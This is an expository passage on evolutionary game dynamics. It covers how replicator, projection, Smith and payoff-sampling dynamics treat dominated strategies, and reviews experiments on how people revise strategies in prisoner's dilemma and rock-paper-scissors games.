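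When twins are in the same similarity group, however, the ratio of their shares stays constant, as under the replicator equation. This is because other agents consider the twins in proportion to their shares, and players of either twin consider the alternatives equally often.

Twins in different groups are a harder test, since their ratio does change. Suppose Bus 1 and the car always earn the same, while Bus 2 sometimes earns more and sometimes less. Initially 20 per cent take Bus 1, 20 per cent take Bus 2 and 60 per cent drive. With q = 3/4, equal payoffs keep the gap between the twins' scores constant, so

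(x_1/x_3) × (x_G/x_3)³

never changes, where x_G is the combined share of the buses. If Bus 2 does well until half the population takes a bus, Bus 1 falls to 5 per cent. It has lost three quarters of its riders, while the car has lost a sixth of its drivers. If Bus 2 then does badly until the buses are back at 40 per cent, Bus 1 returns to exactly 20 per cent.

The grouping bias can thus move twins' scores far apart, but its effect cancels whenever the groups return to their earlier sizes. A payoff penalty widens the gap in scores at a constant rate, and its effect never cancels. The bias therefore does not let dominated strategies survive, even though growth rates fail to follow payoffs.

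Equal multipliers in both directions are not enough to guarantee this. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also describe a model in which agents meet people at random but copy similar strategies more readily. Its multipliers are equal in both directions too, but the paper leaves its long-run behaviour open.

### The projection dynamic and the boundary

The projection dynamic has a simple score of its own, but dominated strategies can survive under it. While all n strategies are in use,

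dx_i/dt = F_i − (1/n) Σ_k F_k

Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar (2008), in *The Projection Dynamic and the Replicator Dynamic*, derive this equation from agents who feel insecure when few others play their strategy. Such an agent reconsiders at a rate inversely proportional to the strategy's share, draws a candidate from the list of all strategies, and switches at a rate equal to the payoff gain. The switch rate is

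ρ_ij = [F_j − F_i]_+ / (n x_i)

Under the projection dynamic, a share x_i of agents play strategy i and each leaves it at a rate proportional to 1/x_i, so neither the total outflow nor the inflow depends directly on x_i. Under the replicator equation, both are proportional to x_i. In each case inflow and outflow depend on x_i in the same way, which Sandholm and colleagues call inflow-outflow symmetry. The Smith dynamic lacks this symmetry because only its outflow is proportional to x_i.

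Under the projection dynamic, the difference x_i − x_j changes at the rate F_i − F_j. The difference between twins therefore stays constant, while a dominated strategy steadily shrinks relative to the one that dominates it. Because the difference must stay between −1 and 1, a constant payoff gap of 0.1 forces some strategy to drop to zero within 20 units of time. Under the replicator equation, the difference between the logarithms of the shares changes at the rate F_i − F_j instead, and a logarithm can fall forever without the share reaching zero.

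Whether the dominated strategy survives depends on what happens after a strategy's share reaches zero. An unused strategy stays unused while it earns less than the unweighted average payoff of the strategies in use, and returns when it earns more. Sandholm and colleagues study bad Rock-Paper-Scissors with 2 for a win, −3 for a loss and 0 for a draw, plus a fourth strategy, Twin, that earns 0.1 less than Scissors.

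When Rock is common, Scissors and Twin do badly. Twin disappears first and Scissors soon after, which erases the lead Scissors had built up. Paper then spreads among the remaining players until Scissors earns enough to return. Twin returns 0.016 time units later, when Scissors still has less than 0.1 per cent of the population. The two grow together until Twin reaches about 36 per cent, and the cycle repeats every 1.25 time units.

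Sandholm and colleagues prove that this loop exists and attracts nearby paths. The dynamic is linear between the points where strategies appear or disappear, so they compute those points to 16 decimal places and bound the total error at about 10^(−13). That precision is enough because a range of starting points on the edge between Rock and Paper all lead through the same state.

### Gains and costs of motion

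*Riemannian game dynamics* derives the replicator equation, its nested version and the projection dynamic from one principle. At each state, the population moves in the direction z = (z_1, ..., z_n), with components summing to zero, that maximizes a gain minus a cost. The gain is Σ_i F_i z_i, which positive correlation requires to be positive. The cost describes how hard it is to change the shares and does not depend on payoffs.

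For the replicator equation, the penalty is ½ Σ_i z_i²/x_i, so the same change in share is penalized more when a strategy is rare. Maximizing Σ_i F_i z_i minus this penalty gives z_i = x_i (F_i − m), where m is the same for all strategies. Because the z_i must sum to zero, m is the average payoff F̄.

| Dynamic | Cost of motion | Score of strategy i |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | ½ Σ_i z_i²/x_i | ln x_i |
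| Nested replicator | The same, plus ½ (q/(1 − q)) Σ_G z_G²/x_G | ln x_i + (q/(1 − q)) ln x_G |
| Projection | ½ Σ_i z_i² | x_i |

Here z_G is the total change in group G's share. With shares of 0.3 for each bus and 0.4 for the car, and q = 3/4, the cost of a unit of motion is 3.3 from Bus 1 to Bus 2 and 9.2 from Bus 1 to the car.

A score exists when the cost comes from the second derivatives of a single function of the shares. The score of strategy i is that function's slope in the direction of x_i, up to a constant. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm call these dynamics Hessian, after the matrix of second derivatives. If the slope falls to minus infinity as a strategy's share approaches zero, the share never reaches zero and the extinction proof works. The projection dynamic's slope stays finite, so the proof does not cover it.

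All these dynamics respond linearly to payoffs while every strategy is in use, so reversing the sign of every payoff reverses the motion. The Smith dynamic does not have this property. In the earlier example with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, the shares change at rates of −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 when agents draw from the list. With payoffs of −1, −2 and −3, the rates are 0.17, −0.07 and −0.10 rather than 0.6, −0.1 and −0.5, so no cost function of this kind can reproduce the Smith dynamic.

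In *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of motion from past changes in the shares under known payoffs. They then combine it with untried payoffs, such as a video platform's new reward scheme for its creators, to forecast how the population will respond. They interpret the cost as a description of how individuals revise. For example, a creator may find one kind of video harder to take up than another because it requires new production skills.

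The forecasts were accurate on simulated zero-sum and potential games and on data from YouTube's trending videos in several countries. Wang and colleagues prove error bounds for short-term forecasts, but these hold only if the new payoffs push the population in directions that past payoffs also covered. The method assumes that the cost stays the same when payoffs change, which is false for a population that follows the Smith dynamic. It also assumes that every strategy keeps a positive share, so it can forecast a strategy's decline but not its extinction.

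## What happens when agents try strategies out instead of comparing known payoffs?

Most of the protocols described so far assume that agents know what a strategy earns on average at the current state. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022), in *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics*, consider this unrealistic in a large population, where an agent meets only a few of the others. Under payoff sampling, agents learn what strategies earn by playing them. Osborne and Rubinstein proposed the idea in 1998, using the example of a newcomer to a town who tries each route to work several times and then keeps the one that was best on average. Sethi turned it into a population dynamic in 2000.

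At each revision opportunity, an agent plays every strategy k times, each time against a new random opponent, and adopts the strategy with the highest average payoff. The agent needs to know neither the payoffs of the game nor what other people are doing. If agents revise once per unit of time on average, the mean dynamic is

dx_i/dt = w_i(x) − x_i

where w_i(x) is the probability that strategy i comes out best in the trials.

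When agents try strategies out, any strategy can be a candidate, however few agents play it. Whether an agent adopts a strategy depends only on the few payoffs it happened to receive. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, study a family of such protocols, which differ in the strategies an agent tests, the number of trials and the way the agent breaks ties. In one version, agents test their current strategy and one other from the list, so they select candidates as in the Smith dynamic.

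### One trial of each strategy

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. The gain g and the loss l are both positive, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the earlier example, which had payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, gives g = l = 1.

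Let p be the share of cooperators. With k = 1, cooperation comes out ahead only if the agent meets a cooperator when trying cooperation and a defector when trying defection, which gives 1 against 0. This happens with probability p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = p(1 − p) − p = −p²

Sethi showed that cooperation dies out, but the decline is very slow. From an even split, the share of cooperators after t units of time is 1/(2 + t), which is 8 per cent after ten units and still 1 per cent after a hundred. When cooperators are rare, nearly all of those who revise switch to defecting, but almost as many defectors switch to cooperating after a lucky trial.

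### Two or more trials

*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) shows that a second trial can reverse this result. Suppose agents try each action twice (k = 2) and both g and l are below 1. Cooperating with one cooperator and one defector gives a total of 1 − l, which is more than the 0 from defecting against two defectors. Cooperating with two cooperators gives 2, which is more than the 1 + g from defecting against one cooperator and one defector. Under these conditions, cooperation does better exactly when the agent meets more cooperators in the cooperation trials than in the defection trials.

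That can happen in two ways. The agent may meet one cooperator while cooperating and none while defecting, with probability 2p(1 − p) × (1 − p)². Or the agent may meet two while cooperating and at most one while defecting, with probability p² × (1 − p²). The mean dynamic is therefore

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)³ + p²(1 − p²) − p

When p is 1 per cent, about 1.95 per cent of revising agents choose cooperation, so its share grows. To find where it stops, set the right-hand side to zero and divide by p:

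3p³ − 6p² + 5p − 1 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.282. The share of cooperators rises when it is below this value and falls when it is above, so every population that starts with some cooperators and some defectors converges to it.

Arigapudi and colleagues generalize this result to any k of at least 2. If g and l are both below 1/(k − 1), the population converges to a state in which between 28 and 50 per cent of agents cooperate. The share stays below one half because each of the two sets of trials is equally likely to contain more cooperators than the other, and sometimes they contain the same number. The table gives the share for several values of k.

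| Trials of each strategy (k) | g and l must be below | Share of cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 41% |

The share of cooperators rises with k, the number of times an agent tries each strategy, only if the payoff lost by cooperating shrinks as k grows. In any prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs, everyone ends up defecting if k is large enough, because each strategy's average payoff in the trials is then close to its true average.

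When cooperators are very rare, whether they spread depends on l but not on g, because an agent almost never meets a cooperator while trying defection. With probability of about kp, an agent meets exactly one while trying cooperation and earns a total of 1 − (k − 1)l. If this total is positive, cooperation gains players at about k times the rate at which it loses them. If l is above 1/(k − 1), an agent has to meet at least two cooperators to prefer cooperation, which is so unlikely that cooperation disappears.

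### Survival at a rest point

Under the Smith and BNN dynamics, a dominated strategy can survive only if the population's mix of strategies keeps changing, because agents at a rest point have no reason to switch. Under payoff sampling, it can survive at a rest point, where agents keep switching but the flows between strategies balance. When the share of cooperators is p = 0.282, about 72 per cent of the cooperators who revise switch to defection, and about 28 per cent of the defectors who revise switch to cooperation. Because there are more defectors than cooperators, the two flows are equal, each about 20 per cent of the population per unit of time.

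If g = l = 0.5, defectors earn 0.5 more than cooperators at every state, including the rest point. Defection dominates because it earns a higher payoff against the same opponent, but agents try the two strategies against different opponents. An agent who tries cooperating against a cooperator and defecting against a defector gets more from cooperating, and so can choose it by mistake. These mistakes raise the population's average payoff, which is 0.28 at the rest point and would be 0 if everybody defected.

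### How much depends on selection

Luck in the trials does not preserve cooperation by itself. Suppose that agents still try both strategies k times, but only after meeting someone who plays the other one. This is fair selection combined with the same adoption rule. Cooperators meet defectors as often as defectors meet cooperators, and after each such meeting cooperation wins the trials with a probability below one half. With g and l below 1/(k − 1), the mean dynamic becomes

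dp/dt = −p(1 − p) × (probability that both sets of trials contain equally many cooperators)

Cooperation now dies out. With k = 2 and 28 per cent of agents cooperating, that share falls at a rate of 0.09, whereas it would hold steady if every agent tried both strategies. The difference comes from the selection multiplier. When all agents consider cooperation, its multiplier is 1/p, where p is the share of agents who cooperate, so it is 100 when 1 per cent cooperate.

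Changing the adoption rule while keeping the wide selection has a weaker effect. Suppose that g = l = 0.5 and that agents try both strategies once, then switch at a rate equal to the payoff gap if the other strategy did better. Under fair selection, luck cancels out of this rule and the result is the replicator equation. If every agent considers the other strategy each time, the mean dynamic is instead

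dp/dt = p(2p² − 3p + 0.5)

and the share of cooperators settles at 19 per cent.

Fair selection does not protect against luck in every game, as the earlier example of a safe and a risky action showed.

### Sampling what opponents do

Agents who know the game's payoffs but not the current share of the population playing each strategy can instead sample opponents' actions. In *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection* (Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux, 2015), each agent observes the actions of k random opponents and chooses the best reply to that sample, as if it were the whole population.

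An agent who samples actions and plays the best reply never switches to a strictly dominated strategy, as under the best response dynamic, because such a strategy is not the best reply to any sample. The same is true of a strategy dominated only by a mixture, because at every state some strategy in the mixture earns more. In the prisoner's dilemma, both kinds of agent see a small and possibly misleading sample, but the agent who samples actions judges cooperation and defection against the same people, so defection always looks better.

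Sampling errors can still change which strategy takes over. In one of Oyama and colleagues' examples, strategy A earns 4 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 3 against A and slightly more than 3 against B. An agent who knew the exact shares would choose A whenever more than about three quarters of the population did. An agent who samples four people chooses A only if all four play it, which happens with probability x_A⁴, where x_A is the share of the population playing A. This is less than x_A whenever both strategies are present, so B takes over even if 99 per cent of agents start with A. The same happens if only 37 per cent of revising agents draw samples of four and the rest draw samples of any other size.

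### Comparison with experiments on the prisoner's dilemma

Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compiled 96 studies of the prisoner's dilemma with more than 3,500 participants. The best predictor of cooperation in one-shot games was an index of risk, which measures what a cooperator loses by meeting a defector, while in finitely repeated games it was the temptation to defect against a cooperator. Arigapudi and colleagues use 29 sessions from this survey in which people played one-shot games against strangers. On average, 37 per cent of choices in these sessions were cooperative.

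Arigapudi and colleagues expect people in a laboratory to try each strategy only two or three times, because experiments are short and keeping track of results takes effort. They find that with k = 2 or k = 3 trials, between 24 and 33 per cent of agents cooperate in the long run if l is below 1/(k − 1), however large g is, and none do if l is above it. Cooperation should therefore fall as l rises and barely respond to g, which is what Mengel found for one-shot games.

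There are several rival explanations for cooperation. If people make errors when payoff differences are small, as in the logit model, cooperation should fall as either g or l rises. If they dislike unequal outcomes or want to repay kindness, a larger g should reduce cooperation, because it makes defecting more profitable without changing what the cooperative opponent gets. The effect of l is then ambiguous. Once k is fixed, payoff sampling has no parameters left to fit, whereas some of the rival explanations do.

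The model fits the level of cooperation less well. The average of 37 per cent is higher than the model predicts for either value of k, even in the games most favourable to cooperation. The median value of l in the 29 sessions is 1, so with k = 3 the model predicts that nobody cooperates in at least half of them. Its predicted average across all sessions is therefore at most about 17 per cent.

Later evidence also weakens the claim about l. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed Mengel's data on 73 games. Some of these are not strict prisoner's dilemmas, and in others a pair earns at least as much in total when one player exploits the other as when both cooperate. When both kinds are removed, leaving 36 games, the estimated effect of risk shrinks from −0.255 to −0.045 and is no longer statistically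 significant, although the smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect.

Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 1,993 people. The main ones used eight games that varied risk, temptation and the benefit of mutual cooperation independently. When the same people played all eight games, l had no significant effect, while a larger g reduced cooperation in most comparisons. When each person played a single game, neither had a clear effect. The most robust finding was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays much more than mutual defection. Payoff sampling is consistent with this, because g and l measure the gain and the loss relative to that difference.

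But in four of the eight games l is 2.2 or 3.6, so the model with two or more trials predicts that cooperation dies out. In these games, between 28 and 56 per cent of participants cooperated, depending on the game and the group.

These experiments don't test the sampling mechanism directly, because the participants knew the payoffs and got no feedback between games. Arigapudi and colleagues expect payoff sampling to fit better when people see only their own earnings. According to *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), Cárdenas and colleagues found in 2015 that payoff sampling fits behaviour well in experiments on common-pool resources, such as shared fishing grounds.

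### The centipede game

Cooperation can survive far more trials in the centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop, which ends the game, or continue, which lowers that player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. With four turns, both get 4 if nobody stops, but the player who moves last gets 5 by stopping at the last turn. The other player should therefore stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to the first turn. In every Nash equilibrium the first player stops at once, and both get nothing. The replicator equation and the best response dynamic both lead to such equilibria.

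*Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) studies two populations, one for each role, whose members use payoff sampling. When agents try each strategy once and the game has at least three turns, the state in which everyone stops immediately is unstable. A few agents who continue are enough to upset it, because some agents who try continuing meet an opponent who also continues, and do better than in their other trials.

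Sandholm and colleagues prove that games of three to six turns have exactly one other rest point and that it is stable. Their calculations indicate the same for games of up to 20 turns. At this rest point in the four-turn game, 89 per cent of first movers continue at the first turn, and 24 per cent of second movers never stop. In longer games, almost everybody continues until the last few turns, and the shares hardly depend on the game's length.

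Never stopping is only weakly dominated for the second mover, because it does worse than stopping at the last turn only if the game gets that far. The replicator equation can also preserve weakly dominated strategies, so the more notable result is how much cooperation there is and how far it persists as k rises. In the four-turn game, a stable rest point with substantial cooperation exists for every k up to 34.

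When k = 32, second movers earn 2.21 on average by stopping at their last turn and 2.00 by never stopping. Over 32 trials, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.37, so never stopping appears better about 28 per cent of the time. More trials reduce this noise, but they also lead more first movers to stop immediately, which shrinks the payoff gap between the second movers' strategies and keeps it hard to detect.

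With more than 34 trials, the population mostly cycles. The share of first movers who continue at the first turn swings between 50 and 83 per cent with 50 trials, and between 16 and 45 per cent with 200. Stopping at once becomes locally stable with enough trials, but with up to 100 trials, less than 0.01 per cent of possible starting states lead to it.

### Which equilibria are stable

An equilibrium is strict if everyone plays the same strategy and would earn less with any other strategy. Dynamics in which agents know the current payoffs almost always return to a strict equilibrium after a small disturbance, but payoff sampling may not.

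In *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, Sandholm and colleagues base their stability criteria on rounds of trials in which an agent meets only one deviant. When a small share ε of the population deviates, the probability of meeting two deviants in one round is of order ε², which is small enough to ignore. Meeting one deviant can raise a rival strategy's average payoff above that of the equilibrium strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma. It can also lower the equilibrium strategy's average enough that the next best strategy looks better.

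Arigapudi and colleagues turn this into an exact test for k of at least 2, except in games with certain payoff ties. The equilibrium is unstable if there is a group of other strategies in which each one can win through a single meeting with a member of the group. Otherwise it is stable. Izquierdo and Izquierdo show that checking for such a group takes no more work than repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies.

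Suppose two players get 5 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Agents try each strategy k times and adopt the one with the higher total payoff. If nearly everyone plays B and k = 2, an agent who meets one A player while trying A gets 5 in total, while two trials of B give 4, so B is unstable. With k = 3, A still gives 5 but B gives 6, so B is stable. Every strict equilibrium is stable when k is large enough.

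Payoff sampling can also make mixed states stable. In a Hawk-Dove game between two populations, most models lead to one population of hawks and one of doves. *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (2025) shows that when agents rely on a few trials, both populations often end up with a mix of hawks and doves.

Dominated strategies can survive even more easily if agents test only some of the strategies. Sandholm and colleagues show that a rest point can then include a strategy whose best possible payoff is below another strategy's worst. An agent who tested both would never choose the first, but agents may compare it only with a third strategy that happened to do badly. But if one strategy strictly dominates all the others, everyone ends up playing it if the number of trials is large enough.

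## Which revision rules do people use in experiments?

Laboratory experiments record which strategies people choose, but rarely which alternatives they considered. Most therefore measure how often people switch overall, and cannot separate how people pick a candidate strategy from how they decide whether to adopt it.

### Copying in a prisoner's dilemma

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had 400 biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. A computer placed each group on a 4 × 4 grid with wrap-around edges, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, players chose whether to cooperate or defect with all four. Two cooperators got 30 cents each and two defectors got 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 40 cents and the cooperator got nothing. Players then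 saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, while in the other ten the computer reshuffled them every round.

The groups with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions to keep or switch a strategy. Traulsen and colleagues compared each player's payoff with that of the best-earning neighbour who had played the other strategy, and fitted the Fermi rule to the results. The more this neighbour had earned, the more often players switched, and the fitted payoff sensitivity β was 1.2 per euro.

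At this value, the Fermi rule is almost linear for moderate payoff gaps. With a gap of 50 cents, the probability of switching to the strategy with the higher payoff minus the probability of the reverse switch is 0.29, and a linear rule would give 0.30. With the largest possible gap, €1.60, the difference is 0.74, and a linear rule would give 0.96. So the linear adoption rule behind the replicator equation is a fair approximation for most of these decisions, though Traulsen and colleagues warn that results derived for weak selection may not always apply.

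Cooperators and defectors switched strategies at different rates, which a single curve fitted to both does not show. Separate fits estimate that cooperators switched about 61 per cent of the time when their best defecting neighbour earned 50 cents more than they did, and that defectors switched about 22 per cent of the time when their best cooperating neighbour earned 50 cents less. Pairwise proportional imitation and the Smith dynamic do not allow switches to a lower payoff. At equal payoffs, the estimated rates are 53 per cent for cooperators and 31 per cent for defectors, so payoffs do not fully determine adoption. However, few decisions involved equal payoffs, because defectors usually earned more than cooperators.

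Players also switched to strategies that none of their neighbours were playing. Cooperators surrounded by four cooperators defected in the next round 28 per cent of the time, though this happened in only 45 cases. Defectors surrounded by four defectors cooperated 25 per cent of the time, in 1,400 cases. Pure imitation cannot produce either switch. The defectors' behaviour also doesn't fit Hofbauer and Sandholm's innovation condition, under which agents discover a strategy because it is currently the best, because a player with four defecting neighbours earns 40 cents by defecting and nothing by cooperating.

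Some of these players may have been inviting their neighbours to cooperate. But *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reports the same pattern in groups whose neighbours changed every round, where an invitation makes less sense. Spontaneous switching became rarer over time but remained common. Like noise in the logit dynamic, it keeps a dominated strategy in use even when the population does not cycle.

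### Where the 38 per cent figure comes from

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that imitation accounts for about 62 per cent of strategic choices and leaves up to 38 per cent of changes unexplained. Both numbers are from the start of the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues.

Traulsen and colleagues counted how often a player's next choice differed from the last choice of the best earner among the player and their four neighbours. These mismatches, which include decisions to keep a strategy as well as to change it, made up 38 per cent of choices at first, and their share fell by about 4 per cent of its current level each round. The fitted curve gives a share of about 15 per cent by round 25 and about a quarter over the whole experiment.

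The 38 per cent understates the role of chance, because a random choice between two options matches the best earner's choice half the time. In the model that Traulsen and colleagues fit to the data, players choose at random in 76 per cent of decisions at the start and about 30 per cent at the end, and otherwise copy the best earner. Simulations of this model reproduce the level of cooperation, which began at about 70 per cent and declined.

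Grujić and colleagues show that the remaining 62 per cent is also doubtful evidence of imitation. Defection was almost always the best-earning strategy in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected appeared to copy the best earner. They tested this by keeping every player's choices but randomly reassigning the neighbours 10,000 times. Apparent imitation was only slightly more common in the real data than in the shuffled data. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the apparent imitation would have occurred even if nobody had copied anybody.

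People may also revise their strategies by reinforcement learning, repeating actions that have paid off for them rather than copying others. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) simulated players under several update rules and found that only reinforcement learning reproduced all the experimental outcomes it considered. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* likewise finds that network structure hardly affects its simulated learners, which agrees with laboratory results but not with many imitation models. Zheng and colleagues caution that experiments have not yet tested the learning rules directly, and that other models of limited rationality may fit the same data.

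### Whom people look at

Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, came closer to observing selection by charging people for information. At the University of Groningen, 200 participants, mostly students, played in groups of five, choosing between two options for 20 rounds in each of four settings. Three of the settings involved interaction with others. In the social dilemma, cooperating raised the others' payoffs but always lowered the cooperator's own, apart from random noise. Before each choice, participants could buy up to four pieces of information, each of them one group member's previous choice or payoff.

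In nearly 87 per cent of requests, participants asked either for the choices of all four others or for the choices and payoffs of two others. Among the 145 who requested information in all three social settings, 69 mostly looked at choices in every setting and 23 mostly looked at success. Participants looked at others in only about 36 per cent of their decisions, so they usually revised without seeing a role model. When they did not look, they cooperated 63 per cent of the time after cooperating and 16 per cent of the time after defecting.

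A month later, van den Berg and colleagues regrouped 160 of the participants by whether they had looked at others' choices or others' success. Both kinds of group started at about 35 per cent cooperation, but the groups that looked at choices went on to cooperate more. Those who looked at success tended to switch when the other option had earned substantially more and to stay when the difference was small. Their behaviour resembles imitation with payoff comparison, plus some inertia. They saw only two people at a time, and with samples of two, the list and majority rules of Mertikopoulos and Viossat are the same as fair selection.

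Unlike the conformists in cultural evolution models, participants who looked only at choices did not copy the majority disproportionately. In Groningen, people who had just defected switched to cooperation 35 per cent of the time, however many others had cooperated. People who had just cooperated were more likely to continue when more of the others had cooperated. Players in the German data were even less conformist. They cooperated less than half the time even when all four neighbours had, and those who had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had.

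These results are weak evidence about conformity outside social dilemmas, because in a dilemma a cooperating majority also gives people an opportunity to exploit others or a reason to return a favour. Averaging across people may also hide conformity. Van den Berg and colleagues discuss a study of a social dilemma in 14 Indian villages that found no support for either conformism or success-based learning. They object that its analysis treated everybody as learning in the same way, so it could have missed a mixture of conformists and success-based learners. Several earlier experiments, including one by Efferson and colleagues in 2008, had suggested that people differ in how they use social information.

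Fair selection also assumes that everyone is equally likely to serve as a role model. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* reports an online quiz with 225 participants, in which 91 were never copied and five were each copied more than 40 times. In 16 of the 20 groups that could see information about success, the most popular participant was copied more than ten times. Unequal attention biases the selection of strategies only if popular people choose differently from the rest. That is likely when people seek out high scorers, because payoffs then affect which strategies people sample as well as which they adopt.

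### Does play keep cycling?

Under the Smith and BNN dynamics, a dominated strategy can survive only if the population never settles. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, tested whether groups of people keep changing strategies in this way. They ran 11 sessions with eight students each, in which everyone played against the whole group's current mix of strategies in three-minute periods. A coloured map on the screen showed what every possible choice would earn at that moment. Players could therefore compare all strategies directly, as in innovative dynamics, without needing another player to imitate.

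In the unstable game, a draw was worth 60 points, a win added 6 or 12, and a loss subtracted 30 or 60. In the stable game, wins added more than losses subtracted. Both games had the same Nash equilibrium of a quarter Rock, a quarter Paper and half Scissors.

When players' choices moved gradually towards their targets, the unstable game produced steady cycles, about ten in a typical period. Reversing the order in which the strategies beat one another reversed the direction of the cycles, as the theory predicts. Play in the stable game kept circling about 0.1 from equilibrium, when it should have settled down.

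The cycles in the unstable game were larger than those in the stable game but smaller than two standard models predict. The replicator equation predicts cycles that grow until they reach the edge of the triangle of population states. The best response dynamic predicts a smaller loop, with an average squared distance from equilibrium of 0.187. All the observed averages were significantly below this. Cason and colleagues find that noisy best responses fit the data better.

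Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, used a simpler design, in which 360 students played 100 rounds in groups of 12. A loss paid 0, a draw 1, and a win 1.1, 2 or 4, depending on the session. The equilibrium, with equal shares of the three strategies, is unstable when a win pays 1.1. To measure how far a group was from equilibrium, they counted how many players would have to change their choice to produce four of each. If players chose independently at random, the average would be 1.9, and 95 per cent of session averages would fall between 1.7 and 2.1. When a win paid 1.1, nine of the ten sessions were above this range. Of the other 20 sessions, 19 were within it and one was below.

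In half the sessions, players learned only their own payoff and the group's average after each round. They were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice that had earned more than average than one that had earned less. They could not imitate others' strategies because they were not told what others had played, yet the shares playing each strategy still moved round the triangle in the predicted direction. In the remaining sessions, players learned their own payoff and how many people had chosen each strategy. There, Hoffman and colleagues found a weaker effect of 3 percentage points when they modelled players as choosing between ways of replying to the previous round's most common choice. The information people receive seems to influence which revision rule they use.

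Both of these experiments match each player against the whole group. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) also observed persistent cycles when people met in random pairs in separate rounds. In *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024) used control theory to steer groups towards a chosen equilibrium. The distribution of strategies, the cycles and the speed of convergence all agreed with evolutionary predictions.

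Cycles in play do not show how people select candidate strategies. In *Laboratory RPS Game Experimental Evaluations of the Evolutionary Dynamics Theories*, Xu, Yang and colleagues had 12 groups of six people play 300 rounds of standard rock-paper-scissors. They measured the direction and speed of change at each of the 28 possible population states and compared them with five dynamics. The scores for similarity in direction were 0.79 for the replicator equation, 0.77 for the Smith dynamic, 0.63 for both BNN and logit, and 0.55 for a best response to a sample of two. None of the five matched the data fully.

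The near tie between the replicator and Smith dynamics is unsurprising in this game, where the average shares of the three strategies were 32, 36 and 32 per cent. When each strategy has about a third of the population, an agent who draws a strategy from a list is nearly as likely to consider any given one as an agent who meets a random person. The selection multiplier is then close to one, and the two dynamics move the shares in almost the same direction. To tell the two rules apart, an experiment needs a strategy that is rare but worth adopting.

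### Has anyone tested a feeble twin?

None of these experiments included a feeble twin, so they do not test the survival theorems directly. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, added a fourth strategy, called Dumb, to Rock-Paper-Scissors, but Dumb has a weight of one half in the Nash equilibrium, so it is not strictly dominated. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Pulse in collapse*, studied the repeated elimination of dominated strategies with human players and concluded that their observations support evolutionary game dynamics. They examined how play collapses onto fewer strategies, not a population that keeps cycling.

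People keep cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, including in the sessions Mengel surveyed, even though cooperation is strictly dominated in monetary payoffs. But they may cooperate out of fairness or in the hope that others will reciprocate, so their earnings may not capture everything they care about. A feeble twin of Scissors, which is a copy that always pays slightly less, has no such appeal, so it is a cleaner test of whether dominated strategies persist.

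The data from Cason and colleagues suggest what such a test might find. They illustrate their noisy best response model with two levels of precision, 0.2 and 0.5 per point. If a twin of Scissors always earned one point less than Scissors, the logit formula implies that the twin would have 82 per cent as many players at the lower precision and 61 per cent as many at the higher one.

Running the test in both the stable and the unstable game would help separate noise from the advantage of rarity. Under the logit dynamic, the ratio of the twin to Scissors would be the same in both games. Under the Smith dynamic, the twin would die out in the stable game but could survive in the unstable one. Play in the stable game never quite settled in the laboratory, so the difference between the games might be smaller than the equations predict.
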